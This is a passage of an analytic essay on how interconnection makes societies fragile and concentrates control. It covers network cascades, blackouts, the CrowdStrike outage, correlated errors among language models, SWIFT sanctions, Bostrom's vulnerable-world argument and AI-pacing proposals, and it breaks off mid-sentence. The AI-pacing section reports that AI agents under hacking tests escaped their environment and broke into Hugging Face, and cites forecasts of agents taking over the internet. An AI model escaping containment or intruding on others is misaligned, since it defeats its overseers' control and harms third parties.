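Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node within each network, and S the share still working at the end. For very large random networks:

- One network alone: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))
- Two networks that depend on each other: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The square appears because a node now has to belong to the main body of both networks. With four links per node, an initial failure of 38 per cent leaves 55 per cent of a single network working, and 37 per cent of a coupled pair. At 39 per cent, the single network keeps 54 per cent, but the pair collapses completely. The single network declines gradually and reaches zero only when 75 per cent of its nodes fail at the start. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, treats the abrupt collapse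 as the mark of interdependence. Coupling can also remove an advantage some networks have alone. A network with a few large hubs usually survives random failures well, because most failures hit minor nodes. But *Spatial Networks* (2010) points out that in a coupled pair, a hub can depend on a minor node in the other network.

The standard example is the blackout that left almost all of Italy without power on 28 September 2003. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) attributes it to the coupling between the electricity grid and the communication network, in which failed power stations disabled Internet servers and the loss of those servers shut down more stations. *Multilayer Network Science* (2024) traces such a cascade step by step on maps of the two Italian networks. Europe's grid operators gave a simpler explanation after their investigation. A power line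 in Switzerland failed after contact with a tree, a second line overloaded, and the remaining lines into Italy disconnected within seconds. Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity that night and could not replace it in time.

The blackout is therefore better evidence of overload and dependence on imports than of the back-and-forth collapse in the model. The model may also make a real country look more brittle than it is. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) analysed the Italian networks and found them robust to total failure, though parts were very vulnerable. The model's random networks, in which every node needs exactly one partner, are a severe case. Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin showed later in 2010 that the collapse becomes gradual again if enough nodes can work without a partner. A control centre with its own generator has this kind of slack.

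Italy's imports carried the failure across the border, but a largely isolated grid has failed at least as badly. In February 2021 a winter storm disabled power stations across the south-central United States. Most of Texas has its own grid, which could import only about 1,200 megawatts, and more than 4 million homes and businesses lost power, many of them for days. The grids to its north and east suffered from the same cold, but they imported up to about 13,000 megawatts from places farther east and had far smaller power cuts. This matches the bank model below its threshold, where spare capacity elsewhere covers a regional loss. Food trade works the same way when one country's harvest fails and another's does not. In both cases, imports can help only if the suppliers are not short at the same time.

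### Many parts, one mistake

Parts of a system can fail together even when the failure doesn't spread from one to another. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that runs deep inside Windows, and computers that installed it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Because many of CrowdStrike's customers were large organisations, the crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters around the world. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

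The computers crashed because each was linked to the same supplier, not because they infected one another, so the first stage was not a cascade. The cascade came afterwards, when the loss of airline computers left crews and aircraft in the wrong places. A shared supplier may also have power over its customers, but that is a separate issue from accidents.

Spare computers running the same software would have crashed too, as the backup on the Ariane 5 rocket did. In *A Rubicon*, the computer security specialist Geer argues that duplicates protect against random faults such as worn parts, but make matters worse against an attacker because each copy has the same weakness. The only protection against an attacker is a different mechanism that does the same job. Geer argues that manual methods rarely share a way of failing, while software methods nearly always do, and he would accept some inefficiency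 to keep alternatives such as cash. His argument about shared flaws is persuasive, but he goes too far when he claims that total risk always rises with total dependence. In the bank example, a bank with four debtors is safer against a loss of 7 than a bank with one.

AI models may create the same problem in decisions. Much of the present concern about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Computer security researchers already commonly compared monoculture to a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that it can do harm even without a shock of that kind. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order, using either their own ranking or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm,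 the second firm hires the next person on the same list, with the same errors that misled the first. Its own ranking would be less accurate but independent. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under certain conditions each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

Using models from different companies does not fully solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and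 designs. These shared errors make a second model a weaker check than it seems. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it accepted many wrong answers that it would also have given.

They also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of that gap is desirable, because competent judges should agree about an applicant who can't do the job.

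The same difficulty affects most of these measurements. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement independent models would show, and that models can agree simply because some questions are harder than others. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this by looking only at cases where both models were wrong, but people and models are both more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, some of whose answers may have been in the training data. These figures are less striking than they look, because even two forecasters who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors, missing by the same amount in the same direction each time.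 There is good evidence that models share errors, but it does not establish that they share more than the human experts they might replace.

Raghavan himself has since become more sceptical of the alarm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without work but not how many do. They also found in simulations that a single algorithm built by averaging many independent estimates chose better candidates than the separate algorithms did, though they doubt anyone could build it cheaply. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

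These replies are convincing about hiring in ordinary conditions, but much less so about sudden failures, where the number of victims is not fixed in advance. If every hospital relies on one diagnostic model and an update corrupts it, nothing guarantees that half the hospitals will still get the right answer. The averaged algorithm combines many opinions, but it is still a single system, so a fault in it would reach all its users at once.

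### Breaks that keep most of the benefit

Modular design, the usual answer to this problem, divides a system into groups with strong links inside them and weak or breakable links between them. Its drawback is that it can make smaller shocks worse. In the five-bank example, separate groups lost two or three banks to the smaller shock, while the complete network lost only one. Links that operators can cut quickly could in principle let groups share slack in ordinary trouble and separate in a disaster. Power grids already have automatic switches for this. But a person or device must decide during the shock which kind it is, and in 2003 the lines into Italy disconnected to avoid damage just when Italy most needed them.

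Introducing changes gradually can contain a shock with less disruption than dividing a system into separate parts. After a faulty update caused the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines. Its customers keep the same supplier and software, and most only wait slightly longer for updates. Staged release works because problems with a bad update appear quickly. It would do little against a flaw that stays hidden until a rare event triggers it everywhere.

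The number of links is thus a poor guide to a society's fragility. Interconnection lowers resilience when a shock exceeds the spare capacity that the connected parts can share, and a smaller shock is enough if each part needs all of its links to function. Shared suppliers and software add to the danger because they can make many parts fail at once, so the spare capacity runs out when it is most needed. An optimised society will probably meet these conditions more often than a wasteful one, because it cuts spare capacity and settles on whichever product is cheapest or best. It could avoid these conditions and keep most of its connections if it paid for larger reserves and some second-best alternatives that work differently.

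## How interconnection can concentrate control

A supplier whose faulty update can crash 8.5 million computers could also crash them on purpose, or because a government ordered it to. Premise 2 holds that connections create such points of control as well as cascading failures. Connections could concentrate control in two ways. Someone who controls a heavily used point in a network can use it against everyone who depends on it. Alternatively, people who fear that a single accident or attacker could ruin them all may ask for an authority strong enough to prevent it.

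### Why networks grow hubs

The best-known account of how position in a network can give power is *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They argue that networks tend to become more lopsided as they grow, until most traffic passes through a few hubs. Earlier theorists of globalisation, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, stressed that connected countries depend on each other and expected imbalances between them to shrink.

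One cause of concentration is preferential attachment, the tendency of newcomers to link to members who already have many links. In the simplest model, members differ only in when they join, and a newcomer links to member i with probability k_i / Σk, where k_i is i's number of links and Σk is the total for all members. Each member's number of links then grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the network's size. When the network reaches 10,000 members, the hundredth to join has on average about ten times as many links as the latest.

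In real markets, hubs also form for stronger reasons. A messaging service is more useful to each user when more people use it, and one central exchange is cheaper to run than thousands of separate lines. Once a hub exists, a user who leaves alone loses contact with everyone who stays. This loss, which New Paradigms Forum's *Weaponized Interdependence, U.S. Economic Statecraft, and Chinese Grand Strategy* calls an exit cost, can leave users with no real alternative. All of this can happen without a plan, as it did when Namqem used up its margins.

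A state with authority over a hub can observe what passes through it, which is called the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which is called the chokepoint effect. The first is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could see every cell. Both effects existed before computers. Before the First World War, Britain was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance, so its military planners could see where strategic goods were going and how to stop them. Britain also held a near monopoly on the communications that trade relied on, which Germany tried to escape by developing wireless.

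### SWIFT and Iran

SWIFT, a cooperative with its headquarters near Brussels, carries the messages that banks send one another to arrange payments. A group of European and American banks built it because they worried about depending on a messaging system that a rival, the bank now called Citibank, had developed in the 1970s. SWIFT sent its first message in 1977. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopolistic position and made it open its network to more institutions. This unintentionally helped SWIFT grow, because those institutions came to depend on it too. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

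The United States first used the hub to gather information. After the September 2001 attacks, its Treasury demanded SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and the public learned of this only in 2006. In 2012 the European Union forbade SWIFT to serve a list of Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them. Most regained access in 2016, after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. In May 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement and reimposed sanctions, many of which applied to foreign firms with no American presence. European governments protested, but SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks again that November.

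Farrell and Newman expected the United States and its allies to have both powers over financial messaging "so long as they agree". In 2018 the United States prevailed even though its allies disagreed, because it could threaten penalties against SWIFT and the international banks that run it. A state may therefore control a hub outside its territory if the hub's owners need something the state controls, such as access to dollars.

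The effects of excluding Iran from SWIFT are harder to determine. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half after 2012, but the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in the same year, so the loss of SWIFT explains only part of the fall. Iran accepted a nuclear agreement in 2015, but after the second disconnection it enriched more uranium, and its government stayed in power. Control of the hub let outsiders do Iran great harm without giving them the power to govern it.

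### What a hub's holder needs

A state has this power only if traffic passes through one hub or a few, it has physical or legal authority over them, and its own laws and agencies allow it to use that authority. A commodity with many sellers and no shared infrastructure therefore gives a state little to control. The internet meets these conditions only in part. About 300 cables carry 97 per cent of the traffic between continents, and a few American companies dominate online services, so the United States can obtain a great deal of information. But Farrell and Newman find that it lacks the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off from the network. Privacy laws in Europe also make observation harder.

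Users must also have no substitute, and this becomes less true as the holder uses its power. When SWIFT disconnects a bank, the bank's messages can no longer be observed there, and countries that expect to be next have a reason to leave early. But leaving is slow. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain created INSTEX, a company meant to let European firms trade with Iran without using dollars. Few firms would risk their American business to use it, so it completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. Russia and China have built their own messaging systems, which gave Russian banks another channel when the European Union removed several of those banks from SWIFT in 2022. These systems reduce Western power over payments, but they also give Moscow and Beijing hubs to control, much as SWIFT replaced one bank's system with a larger chokepoint.

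Most of this evidence concerns states that coerce other states, whereas the argument about tyranny concerns rulers and their own people. A government can obtain authority more easily at home, because it already makes the law for the banks and telephone companies on its territory. In February 2022 Canada's government used emergency powers, without first going to court, to have banks freeze about 280 accounts linked to protesters who were blocking roads. The freezes took effect almost at once. The government gave up the powers after nine days, and in January 2024 a federal court ruled that it had acted unreasonably in invoking them. A hub makes it quick and easy to exclude people, but courts can still review the decision, and bank staff still have to carry out the order.

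### The vulnerable world

The other mechanism needs nobody to seize a hub, because people ask for control. Bostrom (2019), in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, gives the most careful argument for why they might have reason to. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning useful, or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The argument then runs as follows:

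1. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make devastation extremely likely. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
2. The cause would be the present semi-anarchic condition, with its weak policing, weak global governance and mixed motives.
3. Humanity could try to stop inventing, or to change those motives, but neither is likely to work well enough.
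4. That leaves very effective policing against individuals, and global governance against arms races and against profitable activities that ruin everyone.

Bostrom presents the first step as an open hypothesis. He thinks ordinary policing would fail if it were true, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose 8,000 people, about one in a million, could build such a weapon, and each had one chance in 10,000 of using it in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year would be 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55 per cent. If police stopped 99 attempts in 100, the yearly chance would fall to 0.8 per cent, but the chance of at least one attack over a century would still be 55 per cent.

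In his thought experiment about near-perfect policing, everybody wears a "freedom tag" all the time. The tag sends out encrypted video and sound, software looks for signs of forbidden activity, and "freedom officers" can step in before the crime. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a news summary that circulated on the Extropians mailing list, gives his estimate that fitting everybody with a $140 tag would take less than 1 per cent of world output. Tags for the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would cost about $1.1 trillion, which was roughly 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, or 0.8 per cent after allowing for lower prices in poorer countries. The estimate is therefore about right for the tags, but it does not count what people would lose if somebody misused them.

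### Objections to the argument

The most serious objection concerns that loss. A worldwide monitoring system strong enough to stop every attacker would also be strong enough to stop every opponent of whoever ran it. If it had one chance in 100 each year of falling into a tyrant's hands, the chance over a century would be 63 per cent. The yearly chance is invented, like the 8,000 attackers, but anyone who bases the decision on small yearly risks has to count the risk of tyranny as well as the risk of attack. Intrusive policing might also create some of the angry people it is supposed to watch.

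The argument can also make almost any power look reasonable, including the power to censor research or to decide who may study biology, if the alternative is a small chance of losing civilisation. By the same reasoning, a small chance of permanent tyranny is an equally good reason to refuse that power. The argument is not enough to determine how much control to accept without estimates of the two risks, which nobody has.

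Bostrom claims less than his critics sometimes suggest. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, described his plan as a cure for every danger. A commenter replied that Bostrom calls the protection a considerable reason for surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason depends roughly on how probable the hypothesis is. The commenter also noted that Bostrom discusses the drawbacks of both measures. The essay's author conceded that Bostrom argues "pro tanto", meaning that other reasons may outweigh this one. The tags are likewise an extreme hypothetical case, not a recommendation.

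Resilience offers another defence. The yearly risk of devastation is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one gets past the police and the chance that a successful attack grows into devastation. Making a successful attack a hundred times less likely to grow into devastation reduces the risk as much as stopping 99 attempts in 100. Against an engineered disease, this might mean clean air in buildings, stores of protective masks, and regions that can close their borders and still feed themselves. The effects of several partial defences multiply, so none has to be perfect, and many different bodies can provide them. Whether they would cost less than surveillance depends on the weapon. They would do little against one that destroyed whole cities at once.

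The fragility claim also bears on the consent claim. A smaller blow can devastate a society with thin reserves, so more technologies are black balls for it, and the case for policing everybody becomes stronger. Rebuilding reserves weakens that case even if people still disagree about liberty.

### A guard on every spacecraft

Forethought's proposal takes the demand for control to an extreme. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", an AI far more capable than any human, which would remain stronger than anyone in the colony the probe founds. It would inspect industry and computing, prevent the creation of rival AIs that could overpower it, and stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of it. It would enforce a narrow set of laws against such things as theft between star systems, destroying the universe and creating vast suffering. Colonists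 would otherwise govern themselves.

Forethought recognises that this would lock in a set of rules and that one bug could affect every colony, because the guards would be identical. If the guards instead used ten different designs, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, all ten would almost never fail together, but there would be a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one was flawed. Using different designs is therefore safer if a failure stays local, but more dangerous if one rogue colony can destroy everything, which is the fear that motivates the scheme.

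Forethought holds that nobody should trust any present government with the power this proposal would grant, because tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It would probably oppose the proposal unless engineers could guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow code, a condition that applies well before anyone settles another star.

### The calls to pace AI

In 2026, people who build AI made a milder demand for oversight. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI. The signatories wanted the option to gain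 time, but did not call for an immediate pause.

They say a government is needed because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by carrying on, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone held back. The forest owners who stopped keeping firebreaks were in much the same position.

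In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a fuller proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and forecasts that a more capable group of agents like those in July could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two of research before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, adds an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

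None of this resembles a freedom tag, because the evaluators would watch only a few companies. Such light oversight is possible only because few companies can build the most advanced models. If thousands of groups could build equally dangerous ones, achieving the same goal would require watching far more people.

Evaluators can observe companies but cannot exclude them. Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Early experience supports him. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Effective oversight would need penalties, and whoever could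 impose them would hold a chokepoint over the industry.

A different worry is that an agreement between companies could entrench the leaders. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute whose model is about six months behind the leaders, who fears that a freeze would let today's strongest company dominate the market. He is right about a freeze, but a limit on only the most advanced models would have the opposite effect. If the leaders moved at half speed and Bellamy's institute at full speed, the institute would catch up in a year. Without any limit, a company whose AI improved itself might pull further ahead than any cartel could. The cost of complying with the rules could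 still drive out small firms, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues, so the effect on competition depends heavily on which firms the rules cover.

Pacing AI development internationally would bring back power by position. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them away from China while others slow down. Only a handful of firms make either, so the state that controlled the supply would decide who could build advanced AI. This would be the chokepoint effect, used for safety. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". A Chinese official could believe that even if every American involved were sincere.

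So far the demand has not produced much central control. President Trump rejected a slowdown. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the accord Trump signed with the heads of the largest companies on 29 September leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. This counts against the idea that fear leads quickly to central rule, although nobody had been hurt in July and a deadly incident might change the response. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed the July statement because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI also signed, but hoped the tools would not become sprawling or excessive.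 Legislators who write the rules before a disaster have time to limit what inspectors may see and to set a date when the inspectors' powers end.

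## Whether a central authority can know enough to govern well

People who give a central authority power in return for safety assume that it will know how to use it. According to premise 3, rulers' ignorance is one of the old limits on central rule, and according to premise 4, AI loosens this limit. Whether it does depends on why rulers have known so little, because AI helps with some causes of their ignorance much more than with others.

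### Lange's prices and Hayek's tin

In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange described how a socialist economy could work without private owners. A planning board would set a price for every good used in production. The managers of state factories would take these prices as given, choose the cheapest way to produce, and expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price of any good that ran short and cut the price of any that piled up. In the 1960s Lange wrote that a computer could solve the necessary equations in less than a second, and that this made the market look old-fashioned.

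Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, had already answered that nobody has the numbers the equations need, and that this is a harder problem than solving them. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is idle. It changes daily, and people often can't put what they know into words. A central office receives statistics instead, and to compile them clerks must lump together goods that differ in location and quality. In Hayek's best-known example, a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing why. Lange's board could raise the price too, but it would first have to notice the shortage, and it would have to do this for every grade of every good in every town.

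Hayek thought the economic problem was mainly how to adapt quickly to change, and his argument is strongest where conditions change quickly. It is weaker for routine tasks and for harms that market prices don't reflect, such as smoke or infection.

### Simplifying a society in order to see it

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described a different obstacle, which is that states remake what they govern so that officials can count it. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, usually Norway spruce, because they could then predict how much timber each plot would yield. The first crop did very well, but growth in the second often fell by 20 to 30 per cent because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. The mistake took most of a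 century to show because a crop of spruce takes about 80 years to mature.

Scott found the same pattern in collective farms and in Tanzania, whose government moved at least 5 million people into planned villages in the 1970s. He did not blame maps and registers themselves, since a state also needs them to vaccinate children. In his account, simplification causes errors that no one can stop when control is concentrated. Disaster requires a ruler with great confidence in a plan, a state willing to force it on people, and a society too weak to resist.

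AI weakens one reason for simplifying, because a forester whose computer can track every tree has less need to plant only spruce. But the computer tracks only what someone thought to measure, and a perfect record of the trunks would still have left out the soil. People also change their behaviour when their careers depend on what is measured. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), an essay on AI and dictatorship, describes China's campaign against rural poverty, which President Xi Jinping had presented as a triumph of big data and AI. Some officials met their targets by moving poor villagers into city flats, where the villagers fell back into poverty. Xi later expressed doubts about "uniform quantitative targets".

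### What frightened people report

The more powerful and feared a dictator is, the less he can tell who supports him, because everybody has a reason to profess loyalty. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the "dictator's dilemma." Another economist, Timur Kuran, studied the same problem among citizens. He used the term "preference falsification" for cases where social or political pressure leads people to express views in public that they don't hold in private.

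Kuran used a small example to show how much this can hide. Ten people live under a government they dislike. One of them will protest whatever happens. Each of the others will join only when a certain share of the group is already protesting, which is 20 per cent for two of them and 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent for the rest. One person protests and nobody follows. But suppose one of those with a threshold of 20 per cent becomes slightly angrier and will join at 10. She is now the second protester, which brings in a third, and the protest grows until nine of the ten have joined. Watts modelled cascades of this kind. Until the second person joins, the ruler sees only one protester. The citizens know little more than he does. When researchers asked East Germans after 1989 whether they had expected the revolution a year before it happened, 76 per cent said it had taken them completely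 by surprise, and only 5 per cent said they had expected it.

Fear also affects whom a ruler listens to. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a mathematical model in which repression lowers the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose later. He therefore puts more weight on his advisers' loyalty and less on their competence, which makes serious mistakes more likely. The model explains how a rational ruler could end up badly informed, but it doesn't test whether this happened in Moscow. Farrell and his co-authors also think Vladimir Putin misjudged Ukrainian morale and the strength of his own army.

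Rulers know about the problem and try to get around it. Many authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read, or invite citizens to send petitions. Chinese censors have sometimes left complaints online, possibly because the leadership learned something useful from them. The difficulty, according to Farrell (2023) in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, is that such rulers want to know what the public thinks without letting the public know it too.

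### China's famine of 1959 to 1961

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's Great Famine, most of them in the countryside, where the food was grown. The central government controlled how people produced, distributed and ate food. It stopped peasants from leaving their villages and had banned private trade and private stores of grain, so households had no reserves of their own if the plan went wrong.

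Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, set out to explain two surprising facts. Although the harvest fell in 1959 and the state took a large share of it, the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass deaths. During the famine, though not in other years, provinces that grew more food per person had higher death rates.

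They attribute this to how the state collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, took a larger share from more productive regions, and could not easily change the quotas afterwards. As an invented example, suppose the government wants to leave each person 200 kilograms of grain. It expects 400 kilograms a head from a fertile region and 250 from a poor one, so it sets quotas of 200 and 50. Both harvests then fall by a quarter, to 300 and 187.5. After delivering its quota, the fertile region keeps only 100 kilograms a head, compared with 137.5 in the poor region, so its famine is worse.

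Officials had exaggerated the harvests, so to test this, Meng and her colleagues estimated production from weather, land and population. They also measured the famine's severity by how many people from each birth year were still alive in 1990. They roughly estimate that inflexible quotas caused 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. They cite a 2011 study by James Kung and Shuo Chen that attributes about 16 per cent of the deaths to politically radical officials who took more grain.

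Slow communication was part of the trouble, and computers could have helped with that, but honest reports were harder to get. In the summer of 1959 Mao Zedong dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the government's economic policies, and started a campaign against others who might agree with him. After that, an official who reported a poor harvest risked his career or worse. A faster network would have brought officials' inflated figures to Beijing sooner without making them more accurate.

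The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that faces elections has a reason to act on the reports. Critics point to deaths in Bihar, India, in 1966 and 1967 and in Malawi in 2002, so the rule may have exceptions, depending on what counts as a substantial famine. Sen's explanation depends on a government's incentives as well as its information. A ruler who knows about a famine but faces neither newspapers nor voters can still keep exporting grain.

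### Where central states did well

Sen also gave some of the best evidence on the other side. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared ordinary death rates, which were about 12 per thousand people a year in India and 7 in China. Given India's population at the time, the difference meant about 3.9 million extra deaths a year, so every eight years India's extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's famine. China had built clinics, trained village health workers and vaccinated widely, much of it under Mao. Indian newspapers were good at exposing famine but rarely reported on people who were always a little hungry.

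Centralised states have also done well in emergencies with one clear goal. In the second half of 1941 the Soviet government moved more than 1,500 large industrial plants eastwards, out of reach of the German army. Democracies also centralised during the war. In early 1942 the United States government stopped civilian car production so that the factories could make weapons. In these cases everybody knew what counted as success, and officials could measure it by counting how many tanks the factories made.

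Concentrated control seems to make a government's results more extreme, though it does not always make the government less competent. In 2005 Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken published a study of 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths is close to random, so a change in economic growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. They compared growth over several years before and after each death, and estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. They found the effect in autocracies, especially those without political parties or legislatures, but could not detect it in democracies.

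Fifty-seven deaths is a small sample, and the growth figures of autocracies are suspect. Luis Martínez compared official figures with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night and reported in 2022 that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as about a third. The finding about leaders still matters, because a society under concentrated control depends on the judgement of a few people and has no ordinary way to replace them when that judgement is poor.

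### Zero-COVID

China's response to Covid showed both the strengths and the weaknesses of central rule. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government built an online system for reporting outbreaks. Local officials had reasons not to tell Beijing about the new illness that appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, and Farrell and his co-authors write that they did not use the system. They punished Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned of a disease like SARS, and kept announcing that there were no new cases until important political meetings in the city were over.

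Once Beijing took over, it acted quickly, closing off Wuhan on 23 January 2020. It later tested whole cities and kept most foreigners out. By early December 2022 China had officially recorded about 5,200 Covid deaths, compared with more than a million in the United States. Even if the true Chinese figure was many times higher, the policy saved a great many lives before vaccines were available.

The Omicron variant spread too easily for this approach. In the spring of 2022 Shanghai, a city of 25 million, spent about two months in lockdown, and many residents ran short of food. The government had also not persuaded enough old people to get vaccinated. In late November only about 40 per cent of those over 80 had received a booster. Officials knew this, because they published the figure. But superiors judged local officials by the number of infections, so an official who spent money on vaccines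 instead of testing took a personal risk.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe how China's zero-COVID policy ended. Local officials had enforced lockdowns rigidly for nearly three years. In November 2022 protests broke out across the country, and demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper to avoid displaying forbidden words. The government, also under economic strain, announced a sweeping relaxation on 7 December, at the start of winter and before the gap in vaccination had closed. It reported about 60,000 hospital deaths over the next five weeks. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in two months (range 0.7 to 4.4 million).

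On the central estimate, that is about 130 deaths per 100,000 people, against more than 300 in the United States over the pandemic to that point. Judged by deaths alone, zero-COVID may have done better than the American response. But the government wasted much of the time the policy had gained. Better data would not have changed that, since the government had the data. It lacked a legislature, a press or an opposition that could make it change course before street protests did.

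### What more computing can fix

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari claimed that AI could reverse the old disadvantage of central rule. Twentieth-century dictatorships tried to collect all information in one place but could not process it. Machine learning works better with more data, so concentrating information, he wrote, "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century". This has considerable support as a claim about calculation.

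*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), estimates how much calculation a planned economy would need. It starts with the roughly 12 million distinct products that the Soviet Union made in 1983. A plan must also specify where each product goes, so with a thousand locations it has 12 billion quantities to set. The number of steps in the best general method for such problems grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times longer. If a computer could handle 12 million quantities in one second, a generous assumption for 2012, it would need about a thousand years for the full plan.

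This obstacle is shrinking. Shalizi noted that computers a thousand times faster could finish the plan within a year. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) reports that the computing used to train the largest AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At a fourfold rate, a thousandfold increase takes five years. This comparison overstates the planner's progress, because that growth came largely from running many chips at once, and planning problems are hard to divide among chips. On the other hand, n^3.5 is an upper limit for problems of any kind. Each product in a real economy directly needs only a few others, and a planning program can use this to reduce the computing required.

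Fixed costs are harder to plan for. A flight uses almost as much fuel and labour half empty as full, so the planner has to choose between running the whole flight and cancelling it. When a plan includes many such choices, no known method is both fast and certain to find the best answer. But markets do not find the best answer either, so a planner who guesses well might still match them.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig go further and argue that AI weakens Hayek's own objection. They model a head office and N local managers, as in a chain of cafés. The number λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when head office directs the branches together. The number α is the share of that effort's value that a manager could realise without head office, and K is the number of branches that head office has the capacity to process. If the managers' knowledge can travel, central ownership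 produces more in total whenever

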